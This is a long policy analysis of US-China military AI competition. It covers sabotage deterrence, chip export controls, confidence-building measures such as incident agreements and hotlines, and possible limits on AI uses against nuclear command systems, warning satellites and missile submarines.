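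According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a country that built superintelligence could threaten its rivals' security if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks, and fear of sabotage might deter the country from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear first strike.

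The threat would work against an American bid for superiority as well as a Chinese one. In fact Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tests the idea by assuming that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). Three things then have to happen, and Delaney puts a rough probability on each, given the ones before it:

| Step | Probability |
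|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a plausible story can become unlikely when every step has to go right.

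The weakest step may be the second. No single moment marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, as a launch does in nuclear deterrence, so the United States could keep expanding its data centres a little at a time. China would also have to fear American superintelligence more than American retaliation. Delaney replies on the proposal's behalf that deterrence can survive some ambiguity, and that China could begin with small attacks to show where its limits were. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered their critics by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent superiority. If they are right, superpowers will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful work is to make those threats less dangerous.

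This proposal fits badly with maximum pressure. Delaney argues that China has little to fear from American superintelligence if its own AI is nearly as good. Stretching the American lead to two years would give China more to fear and so make sabotage more likely. The two policies also call for different data centres. Keeping mutual sabotage possible might mean building them in remote places and leaving them somewhat vulnerable, while protecting an American lead would mean hardening them.

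Mutual sabotage would not remove the need for an agreement either. Delaney argues that a stand-off would last only if each side could verify that the other was not secretly racing ahead. If China were frightened enough to attack American data centres, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

### Whether chip controls work

McGuire's plan and the one Dodge and Hochberg favour both depend on export controls. The Department of War says China is trying to get around these controls in five ways. Chinese companies are getting better performance from weaker chips, stockpiling chips, buying through shell companies and building up domestic production, while state institutions try to acquire foreign designs and engineers. The AI company DeepSeek and its parent, for instance, had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-series chips.

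Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Smuggling is one reason. Another is that developers can increasingly improve their models through better algorithms instead of more computing power, as DeepSeek did. A third is that countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies, which doesn't always require the largest models. Chatham House would add limits on the computing power available for training, on the use of finished models and on access through the cloud, because evading all of these controls at once would be harder.

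Some evidence points to a need to control access to models. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. A laboratory that can learn from an American model has less need to build an equally powerful one, and chip controls do not prevent that learning.

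American policy has also been inconsistent. In May 2025, President Trump scrapped a Biden-era rule restricting chip exports, and he later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, with a 25% tariff. Congress worked on a bill that would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorized places. This inconsistency matters more for McGuire than for most supporters of controls, because his plan requires Chinese leaders to give up hope of catching up. They have little reason to do so while Washington still lets companies sell them advanced chips.

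McGuire agrees that the controls leak, but he thinks Washington chooses to allow the leaks and could stop them. Chatham House disputes a stronger claim than his, since he needs the controls only to slow Chinese AI relative to American AI, not to stop it. DeepSeek's success doesn't show that the controls can't do this, because American companies can use the same efficient methods on far more chips.

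Still, McGuire's argument requires a large slowdown in Chinese progress. For the gap to grow from 8 months to 18 over the next two years, China would have to make only 14 months' worth of American progress in that time, or about 58% of the American pace. For the gap to reach 24 months, China would have to advance at a third of the American pace. McGuire gives no calculation showing that tighter controls would slow China that much.

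It is also unclear how much the PLA depends on the most advanced chips. Bresnick and colleagues found that the PLA was experimenting with the AI already available and counting on small improvements to add up. Software that recognizes a ship or keeps a drone in formation probably doesn't require a giant data centre, though systems that advise commanders may need much more computing power. CSET nevertheless used the procurement documents to support chip restrictions in *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). The argument for restrictions is stronger for the purchases that need more computing power.

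### Whether pressure makes an agreement less likely

Even if export controls worked, they might make an arms-control agreement harder to reach. According to the Department of War, Beijing believes both American parties want to contain China, and it has condemned export controls as an attempt to suppress its development. Under the spiral model, more pressure would strengthen this belief.

Pressure could therefore push p in both directions, since it makes China more afraid of being caught but less willing to trust American promises. In the earlier example, a China that trusted the United States had an 80% chance of complying, and a 50% chance of such trust made p 0.4. Suppose maximum pressure halves the chance of trust to 25%. If a distrustful China still never complies, p falls to 0.2. But McGuire thinks that fear would make even a distrustful China comply. Call the probability of this f.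 Then

p = (0.25 × 0.8) + 0.75f

which is greater than 0.4 when f is greater than about 0.27. With these invented numbers, pressure improves the chances of an agreement holding only if fear alone would keep China honest more than about a quarter of the time.

The value of f depends largely on whether the United States could detect cheating, because China has no reason to fear punishment for cheating that nobody detects. McGuire writes that an agreement made today would be impossible to verify, but he expects more advanced American AI to change that. Durns, Dodge and Hochberg are much less hopeful about detection. If they are right, maximum pressure is a poor way to get an agreement, though it might still be a good way to stay ahead.

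Supporters of pressure can reply that restraint wouldn't build much trust. China's government was promoting technological self-sufficiency two decades ago, long before the current controls on AI chips. McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons, yet they still signed treaties. Dodge and Hochberg think the rivalry comes from incompatible political goals, including China's designs on Taiwan, which an offer of better chips would not change.

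These are reasonable replies, but they don't address how controls affect China's own chip industry. Huawei's founder has said that a group of Chinese companies intends to bring 70% of the semiconductor supply chain the country needs under domestic control by 2028. Even if they miss that date by years, American leverage will probably shrink as they make progress. McGuire would have to get his agreement before that happened. Dodge and Hochberg do not want an agreement, so once the chokepoints were gone, the United States would have to rely on deterrence and on developing AI faster than China.

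## If the PLA seeks parity: mutual restraint and confidence-building

Analysts who think the PLA mainly wants to catch up worry that American pressure will make it hurry. They tend to recommend ways to make the competition less frightening and accidents less dangerous. Most of their evidence comes from journal articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics write for each other. These articles are better evidence that these people feel behind than that the PLA would be content with parity.

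### What Chinese experts write about the United States

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* analyses 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. These experts thought American military AI was better than China's, and they tended to rate it more highly than public evidence justified. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending. CSET compares their fears to the Cold War "missile gap", when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

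The experts worried that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, make its command systems more vulnerable and leave it less time to respond to an attack. The systems they had in mind included an AI-enabled American anti-ship missile and software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study hosted by Lancaster University, covers a longer period, with a sample of 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contain the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". Ninety of them mention the United States, more than mention all other countries combined. The writers mostly wanted China to narrow the gap with the United States, and some thought it also trailed Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University warned that a country that fell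 behind in this technology might never catch up, because a war might not leave it enough time.

CSET's later study, by Sam Bresnick, found similar worries in 59 articles from 2020 to 2022. Many of the writers also distrusted AI itself, fearing that unreliable systems might kill civilians, fire on friendly forces or escalate a war. But Bresnick started with 130 articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles, so their worried tone isn't surprising. He also treated recommendations for improvement as evidence of weakness, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a Chinese expert's career. That is a sensible way to read censored writing, but he probably counted some ordinary suggestions as signs of weakness.

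Some of the findings suggest aims beyond parity. Bresnick reports that Chinese defence scholars see AI as a chance to "catch up to or surpass" the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* finds that Chinese writers are focused on narrowing the gap, "at least for now". All three samples end by 2022, so they miss the procurement requests of 2023 and 2024 that other CSET researchers took as evidence that China seeks military advantage. The studies are also not fully independent, because Bresnick's and the Lancaster study drew on the same Chinese database for overlapping years and may include some of the same articles.

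For arms control, though, the fear of falling behind may matter more than the aim. A military that thinks it is losing has a reason to cut testing short and field weapons it doesn't fully understand, whether it seeks parity or superiority.

### Intelligentization as a reaction

In a Hoover Institution essay from around 2019, the PLA specialist Elsa Kania traces the history of this fear, arguing that the American Third Offset Strategy shaped the PLA's push for military innovation under Xi. The Pentagon launched the strategy in late 2014 to regain an advantage over China and Russia through new technology, including autonomous weapons and human-machine teams. The first two "offsets" were nuclear weapons, followed by the combination of stealth, precision strike and battle networks.

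The timing fits her account. According to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, China's defence community showed little interest in military AI until 2015. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. PLA writers took the win as a sign of what AI could do for military commanders. Later that year the White House published two reports on AI, and many Chinese strategists concluded that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China published its own national AI plan in July 2017, and that October Xi called on the PLA to speed up intelligentization.

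Kania notes that the Third Offset was itself a reaction to China and Russia, which the Pentagon thought were becoming serious competitors, partly by building better battle networks of their own. The United States and China could therefore each see their own programme as a response to the other's, much as the spiral model predicts. Kania thinks AI makes this worse because it often improves existing weapons in ways that outsiders can't observe, so each side is liable to overestimate the other.

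Her account does not present the PLA as purely defensive. She describes Chinese interest in drone swarms that could overwhelm an aircraft carrier, which fits the offset reading, and quotes a senior general on the chance to "leapfrog". China's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese government began supporting AI research in the late 1980s, long before the Third Offset. American policy seems to have sped up a programme that China had other reasons to pursue, and although the PLA was first motivated by fear of falling behind, it could later seek the lead.

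### What these authors recommend

Kania wants major militaries to assess the risks of their own AI before accidents force them to, and the United States and China to look for ways to reduce dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI and cheap drones. She and Andrew Imbrie argue in CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* that rival militaries have reasons to cooperate on safety even when they distrust each other. They acknowledge that helping a rival make its AI safer may also make that rival's weapons more reliable.

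The CSET study of 58 articles combines policies that people usually attach to opposite readings of China's aims. It recommends limiting the PLA's access to data, skilled people and advanced chips, because Chinese experts complained of shortages of all three. It also recommends that the United States avoid an arms race, build confidence with China and negotiate over banning certain autonomous weapons or uses of AI. Evidence that China is behind can therefore support restricting the PLA as easily as reassuring it, since Americans who want to hold it back will see a chip shortage as an opportunity.

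*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* is more hopeful. It argues that because Chinese strategists study and copy American policy so closely, the United States might influence them by setting a good example, such as by keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. This would be easy to try, but China may be more likely to copy American weapons than American rules.

### The menu of confidence-building measures

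Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security drew up a list of possible measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It has four parts:

- For military AI in general, they suggest promoting norms, holding academic exchanges and military talks, and writing a code of conduct.
- For testing, they suggest that governments publicly stress its importance, explain more about how they do it and work towards common standards.
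- For autonomous vehicles, they suggest an agreement on handling incidents, markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas that such vehicles must stay out of.
- For nuclear weapons, they suggest strict human control over launch decisions and restrictions on uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, returned to the idea of an incidents agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It set rules for how these should behave near each other and required the two navies to exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés. Horowitz credits it with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict.

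Rules written for crewed vehicles do not fully cover uncrewed ones. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter that flew in front of a drone and dumped fuel, which would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft.

Horowitz's Autonomous Incidents Agreement would encourage countries to share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those already deployed. Its main purpose would be to keep countries from mistaking accidents for attacks. A country can't easily prove that its software malfunctioned. Nobody can tell how autonomous a boat is by looking at it, and markings would help only if the other side believed them. Horowitz therefore expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, when both sides still want to clear up misunderstandings.

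He also shares Imbrie and Kania's concern about helping a rival. He suggests that the easiest measures may be modern versions of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. They make a weapon safer without making it more powerful. Nobody has yet worked out what the AI equivalent would be.

### A collision between two uncrewed boats

Suppose an uncrewed American surveillance boat loses contact with its operators in the South China Sea and rams an uncrewed Chinese boat. Lawfare describes a similar scenario, in which the US military would want to tell the PLA that the malfunctioning American machine's actions are unintended. Horowitz does not write out a procedure, so the one below is only an illustration.

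Within an hour, the US Pacific Fleet sends a short text message to a duty officer at the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which covers the area. The fleet gives the time and place of the collision and states that the American boat is unarmed and has no crew, and that nobody ordered the collision. It also predicts what the boat will do next, such as drift or head for a set point. The Chinese officer acknowledges the message, and both militaries tell their other vessels to keep clear. A few weeks later, officers from the two navies meet to review what happened. The Americans name the general type of fault, perhaps a lost radio link, and say whether they have fixed it.

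The Americans and the Chinese would each keep much about their own boat secret, including its mission, recordings, software and the exact conditions under which it acts without instructions. Either side could learn the other's secrets by picking up the wreckage, so the agreement should also settle who may recover it. In 2016, for example, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged the radio messages asking for it back, and then ignored them.

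The harder question is why the PLA should believe the message. Say a Chinese commander at first thinks there is a 30% chance that the Americans rammed the boat on purpose. A deliberate attacker would probably claim it was an accident too. If 90% of attackers and all honest operators would send the message, the commander's estimate falls only to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 28%.

Now suppose the Americans also recall every other boat of the same type for two days. If only 20% of attackers would both send the message and recall the boats, while all honest operators would, the estimate falls to

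(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 8%.

The recall is a costly signal in Kydd's sense. With these invented numbers, it has far more effect than the message, so an incidents agreement might be more useful if it specified what each side should stop doing after an accident as well as what it should say. Neither side could risk recalling its boats in a war, which is another reason to expect the agreement to work best in peacetime.

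### Which proposals need the parity reading

None of this requires China to be content with parity. Even a PLA that wanted to dominate the United States would want to decide when a war began, rather than have a faulty boat start one by accident. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes both countries as competing fiercely over AI while worrying about its dangers, especially in nuclear decisions. A Chinese position paper from 2021 warned that military AI could worsen miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

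Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, relied on the same reasoning in a speech on 5 December 2026. According to *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China* (Pearl, 2026), she said Western countries and China "need not agree on everything" to agree on hotlines, incident reporting and testing.

The table sorts the measures roughly. The judgments in the last column are inferences from what each measure would require of the two sides, and the people who proposed the measures may not share them.

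| Proposal | What has to be true for it to work | Does it need the parity reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying each other of accidents | Both sides fear a war that neither chose | No |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Both fear a machine's mistake more than they value a faster launch | No |
| Exchanges about testing | A safer rival is worth the risk of a more capable one | Partly |
| Areas closed to autonomous vehicles | Both would give up some freedom to patrol | Partly |
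| American restraint in tracking Chinese nuclear launchers | The PLA is arming mainly because it is afraid | Mostly |
| Broad limits on military AI | China would stop at parity, and each side could catch the other cheating | Yes |

A recent near-accident shows why the fear is reasonable and how little an incident channel might do about it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, relays a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026. An analyst had used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report, which wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake.

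The Americans could not have reported this accident to China in time because they did not know it was happening. Better checking inside the US military prevented the boarding. The testing measures on Horowitz and Scharre's list address this kind of failure most directly, and the United States could adopt many of them without China.

### Few people propose actual limits

Few proposals call for mutual restraint rather than communication. One exception is RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), which calls for rules on military AI that "constrain both sides equally" and compares them to the US–Soviet talks of the 1970s that limited strategic missiles. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* supports global treaties on autonomous weapons. McGuire favours maximum pressure on China, but says more explicitly than most advocates of confidence-building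 that an eventual agreement should also put modest limits on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this approach treats talks about reducing risk as if they were arms-control negotiations.

Someone can firmly believe that the PLA seeks parity and still not want a treaty, partly because of the verification problem that Dodge and Hochberg raised. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* likewise finds that AI has no equivalent of warship tonnage, which the Washington Naval Treaty limited after the First World War. Horowitz adds that the United States generally opposes limits on its military capabilities but is willing, as an exception, to consider some on AI and nuclear weapons. In the earlier example, even an analyst who put the chance of Chinese compliance at 80% expected little from a broad limit without verification.

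In *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) takes a position between those who want full treaties and those who think China will make concessions only when desperate. He argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust. This is probably closer to what people who favour engagement usually think than the phrase "mutual restraint" suggests.

CSET proposes restraint by the United States alone. It suggests that American leaders weigh the drawbacks before building certain systems, such as AI surveillance that could track China's mobile nuclear launchers by itself. CSET concedes that it is unclear whether China would hold back in return. But Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up their own work, so giving them less to fear might slow them down a little.

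Horowitz gives another reason for this kind of restraint, although he doesn't use it to argue for it. He thinks countries are more likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike. They may also be less willing to promise human control over launch, because an automatic response could look like their only protection. If he is right, an American system that could find every Chinese launcher might make China more willing to automate its response. The United States could then benefit from holding back even if China did nothing in return. The argument against holding back is that the system would be very valuable in a war, and Washington could never be sure that its restraint had reassured China.

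### The unanswered call

In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin used a crisis line to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined to speak to him. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the "proper atmosphere".

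*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) argues that China typically responds late or not at all when the United States tries to reach it in a crisis. Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. Senior American officers could not reach their counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. China often agrees to set up new communication channels after a crisis, then doesn't use them in the next one.

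The title of Freeman and McFarland's article refers to a Chinese view that hotlines encourage American recklessness, as a seatbelt might encourage someone to drive too fast. Most dangerous encounters happen near China, and Beijing would like the US patrols to stop, not to become safer. Michael Green, who advised two presidents on Asia, put it more bluntly in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*: "They want us to be anxious and nervous". Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists see crises as chances to gain advantage, and that Chinese officials are afraid to talk to Americans until their leaders have settled on a response.

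This objection to the collision procedure is serious, and one part of it is a particular problem for the parity reading. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China can't act as openly as the United States in building crisis mechanisms because it is militarily weaker. A PLA that feels behind may want to hide how far behind it is. On this view, China's fear of being behind makes confidence-building desirable but also makes China reluctant to take part, and it might become more willing only after it had caught up.

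The Cold War gives some support to this view. In 1967, Washington used the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have thought hostile. But the Stimson Center points out that the two countries reached their later agreements when relations were improving and their forces were roughly equal, and that their ships and aircraft met all over the world. None of this is true of the United States and China today. Lonergan thinks the Cold War is only a partial guide to AI, because both the politics and the technology are different. She also sets a modest standard for the incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026, which she classes as a confidence-building measure, not arms control.

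Defenders of crisis channels can point out that China sometimes answers. In the fall of 2020, General Mark Milley used the defence line to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not start a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China took the call because it thought an American attack might be imminent. An unexplained ramming might cause similar alarm, and the Americans would be calling to reassure the PLA instead of complaining, so China might answer. The 1999 case counts against this, since Clinton was presumably calling to express regret.

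Freeman and McFarland suggest considering a text-based line, which would let a junior Chinese officer acknowledge a message without having to answer it. They also recommend quiet official meetings and unofficial exchanges that might survive a crisis. Unofficial contacts helped in 2020 by passing Chinese fears to the Pentagon. Some Chinese scholars also want better channels. Tianjiao Jiang, for example, has proposed an AI hotline.

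In *A Crisis in Communication*, Chen (2023) proposes building trust first and using the hotline only for emergencies. That could make a call harder to ignore, but it fits badly with an incidents agreement, which needs officers to report small accidents routinely. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer regular meetings with a narrow agenda, like the existing US–China talks on safety at sea. Regular meetings seem better for handling accidents, provided that China doesn't cancel them whenever relations sour.

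Perhaps the best reply is that a notification can be useful without an answer. In the collision example, the United States sends the most important information, and the PLA only has to read it. The procedure would be much weaker if the faulty boat were Chinese. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody in the Chinese system wants to take bad news to the top. The Americans might then have to work out for themselves whether the approaching boat was broken or attacking.

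## If the PLA seeks an asymmetric offset: limits on specific uses of AI

If the PLA seeks an asymmetric offset, its most dangerous AI is aimed at the few parts of the US military that the rest can't work without, such as satellites, radars and command networks. An agreement that protected some of these could be worth having even if it left most military AI unrestricted. But the PLA may be least willing to give up the uses of AI that most frighten Washington.

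### An offset that leads to superiority

The first American offset strategy, in the 1950s, relied on battlefield nuclear weapons because President Eisenhower refused to pay for an army as large as the Soviet one. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Greg Grant argue in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019) that China has been doing something similar to the United States since the 1990s. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

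The American strength in question was the "battle network". In 1982 a Pentagon programme called Assault Breaker linked an airborne radar, through a ground station that processed its data, to missiles that could destroy tanks far behind the front. A later network helped the United States rout Iraq's army in 1991. When two American carrier groups sailed towards Taiwan in 1996, the PLA could not track them.

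Work and Grant think the PLA's leaders responded with a plan in three phases. The PLA would first look for ways to beat a more advanced enemy, then reach rough parity in guided weapons and battle networks, and finally become strong enough to push American forces far out into the Pacific. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to attack American networks, but another is to lead the world in AI and use it for military superiority.

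If they are right, each of the three readings of China's aims could be correct about a different decade. This complicates arms control, because a PLA in the first phase would want to keep weapons that it might be willing to bargain away in the third.

The evidence is better for the beginning of the plan than for the end. PLA writings from the late 1990s and early 2000s explored how to defeat a more advanced enemy. But Work and Grant concede that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims as a progression to superiority. They infer the plan, with hindsight, largely from what the PLA bought. China's defence spending rose by at least 620% in real terms between 1996 and 2015, and a military with that much new money buys so many kinds of equipment that an analyst can find a pattern in the purchases even if there was no plan.

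Work also had a programme to defend, the Third Offset, of which he was a main architect. Kania thinks it spurred the PLA towards intelligentization. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) notes that Work and Grant recast it as a way to disrupt a Chinese offset already under way, which reverses Kania's order of events.

### The links the PLA wants to cut

The PLA calls attacking networks "systems destruction warfare". According to a briefing by Wuthnow (2026), the theory is that an enemy loses the will and the ability to fight once its "operational system" stops working, provided China's own system survives. The targets are the enemy's systems for command, firepower, information warfare, reconnaissance and support.

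Some of the PLA's recent interests fit this theory well, including drone swarms, cyber tools and satellite-targeting algorithms, which could all be used this way. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) add examples at sea and in space in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). China is allegedly working on an "Underwater Great Wall", in which uncrewed vessels would wait at chokepoints to draw fire, expose enemy positions and ram targets. A Chinese radar satellite that apparently carries AI processors for identifying targets has photographed the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia.

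Disabling a naval base is much harder than photographing it. There is fairly good evidence that the PLA wants to use AI against American networks, but much less evidence that it could do so in a war.

Work gave the best reason to worry about such attacks in *China's Competitive Strategy*, a 2019 interview in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He argued that whoever damages the other side's network first gains advantages that compound, which creates "very high incentives for preemption". A Chinese commander who expected war might want to strike American satellites before the Americans struck Chinese ones, and an American commander would have the same thought. This is dangerous even if neither commander wants a war, and regardless of whether the PLA ultimately seeks parity or dominance.

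### From the reading to the limits

The argument for application limits has four steps:

1. A few links in the American network matter far more than the others.
2. The PLA is directing its AI at those links.
3. Under a ceiling on military AI as a whole, China could cut other programmes and keep the ones that threaten those links.
4. So a useful agreement has to name the uses it forbids.

Suppose China devotes 100 units of effort to military AI, 10 of them to attacks on satellites and command networks. If a treaty cut the total to 50, the PLA could comply by giving up work on logistics, maintenance and training, which would leave the danger to American satellites unchanged.

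The second step is the weakest, because Wang and colleagues found better evidence that PLA units use AI for supplies than that they use it in combat. But the same finding strengthens the third step, since a PLA that uses a lot of AI in its warehouses could cut a lot of it with little harm to itself.

Even if all four steps are right, they show only what kind of limit would help the United States and give China no reason to accept it.

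### Four limits compared

Su and colleagues think states are unlikely to accept blanket bans on AI capabilities that might give them an advantage. They suggest arms control that governs behaviour, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and a 1989 US–Soviet agreement on preventing dangerous military activities. The 1989 agreement is the closer precedent, because it covered harmful interference with the other side's command and control networks in peacetime.

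The table compares four possible limits. Su and colleagues discuss the danger each one would address, but the judgments about what each side would give up and how a breach would be detected are inferences.

| Forbidden use | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems | Cyber operations that might stop a missile before launch | Part of its plan for crippling American command networks | Poorly: an intruder looks like a spy until something breaks |
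| AI-aided tracking of missile submarines and mobile missiles | Its best chance of finding Chinese launchers | Some use of undersea sensors and drones | Ships and aircraft may be visible, but analysis of their data is not |
| Swarm attacks on nuclear forces | One use of its own cheap drones | A cheap way to hit bombers and radars | Clearly, but only after the attack |
| AI-enabled attacks on missile-warning satellites | The same attacks on Chinese satellites | A way to blind the United States early in a war | Debris and close approaches are visible; jamming and hacking are harder to trace |

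In every row, the part about AI is the hardest to check. If an American satellite went dead, the Pentagon might work out that China had attacked it, but probably not whether a person or a program had chosen the target. Negotiators could solve this by leaving AI out and forbidding the attack itself. That rule would be easier to enforce and would also cover human hackers, but it would no longer be a limit on AI.

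A rule about nuclear command systems would also need an agreed list of the systems it covers. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control. The American definition covers all the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decisions and control of forces. An American list of protected systems would therefore be much longer than a Chinese one, and Beijing might suspect Washington of trying to put much of its military off limits.

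Spying complicates the rule further. Chinese and American experts who discussed the subject in 2021 worried that spying on nuclear networks could itself be destabilizing, as could an attack by a third party that wanted to provoke a war. If a ban on attacks still allowed spying, the victim of an intrusion would have to guess what the intruder meant to do next.

The United States would seem to give up the most by accepting limits on AI for tracking. In December 2023, Bloomberg reported that the United States, Britain and Australia planned to test AI that processes sonar data to help track Chinese submarines. But Americans share China's fear of being tracked. A 2024 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that AI and better sensors threatened the American submarine fleet, and argued for putting some missiles on trucks.

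A limit on tracking would be hard to write because a sonar program that can find a missile submarine can usually find an ordinary attack submarine too, and no navy will stop looking for those. Experts also disagree about whether better tracking is always bad. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says AI might make nuclear powers more secure by, among other things, detecting and tracking an adversary's systems more consistently. Better tracking can make the country doing it more secure while frightening the country being tracked.

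The swarm limit is the narrowest and perhaps the most practical of the four. Su and colleagues suggest steps to ensure that AI-guided drones never carry nuclear weapons or attack nuclear infrastructure. In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used such drones to damage Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. It was fighting a conventional war, but these targets were part of Russia's nuclear forces. A limit based on the number of drones would be much harder to define, because 20 drones that coordinate among themselves might be more dangerous than 200 that are directed by one operator and share no information.

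Su and colleagues are also interested in an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think no such system is in operation yet, so no country would have to dismantle anything. They say the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon, because a country could otherwise evade it by calling its system conventional. But this would extend the ban into conventional forces, where the PLA has more use for autonomy.

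### An exchange across uses

China and the United States fear different things, so a trade might work where a single limit on both would not. In a hypothetical trade, China would promise not to attack American missile-warning satellites, and the United States would promise not to use AI to track China's mobile missiles.

| Promise | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| China leaves warning satellites alone | +4 | −2 |
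| The United States stops AI-aided tracking | −3 | +5 |
| Both | +1 | +3 |

Each country would have to give up something useful to keep its promise, so neither would make it alone, but both are better off if they exchange promises. The United States would have to believe that the PLA is arming out of fear to give up tracking for nothing. It doesn't have to believe that if China makes a promise in return.

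The trade looks worse once cheating is possible. The United States gains 1 if both countries comply but loses 3 if China cheats. By the earlier formula, the chance of Chinese compliance has to exceed 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, for the United States to benefit on average, the same threshold as for the broad limit on military AI. China's threshold is lower, at 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4, but China would have no good way to tell whether the United States had stopped using computers to look for Chinese missiles.

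A further problem is that the United States would have to keep its promise every day in peacetime, while China's promise would matter mainly on the first day of a war. The United States might therefore learn that China's promise was worthless just when it most wanted to know where the Chinese missiles were.

Negotiators could partly avoid this problem by trading limits that both sides can observe in peacetime. Chinese satellites might stay a fixed distance from American warning satellites, while American undersea drones stayed out of an agreed area off Hainan, where China bases missile submarines. If either country broke the rule, the other could respond within days. If this cut the American loss from cheating to 0.5 and left the gain at 1, the threshold would drop to about 0.33. But the gain would probably shrink too, because keeping satellites apart would not prevent jamming from the ground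 or hacking.

### Networks with two jobs

The satellites the United States uses to watch for nuclear launches also detect the conventional missiles that China might fire at American bases in Asia. A PLA officer could want to blind them for purely conventional reasons, but an American officer who saw them stop working could reasonably fear that a nuclear attack was next.

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study of American, Chinese and Russian nuclear rivalry, calls this problem entanglement and treats it as one of three areas where AI affects nuclear risk. The other two are nuclear command systems and the balance of nuclear forces.

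AI could make entanglement worse even if everyone wanted to avoid nuclear war. Software that ranks targets by how badly their loss would disrupt a network might rank a satellite highly partly because nuclear forces depend on it. A programmer could prevent this with a list of targets to avoid, but would need to know which satellites and ground stations to include. The United States would have to tell China, which would reveal the most important US weak points. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, expects the sensitivity of nuclear weapons to make such mutual transparency difficult in the near term.

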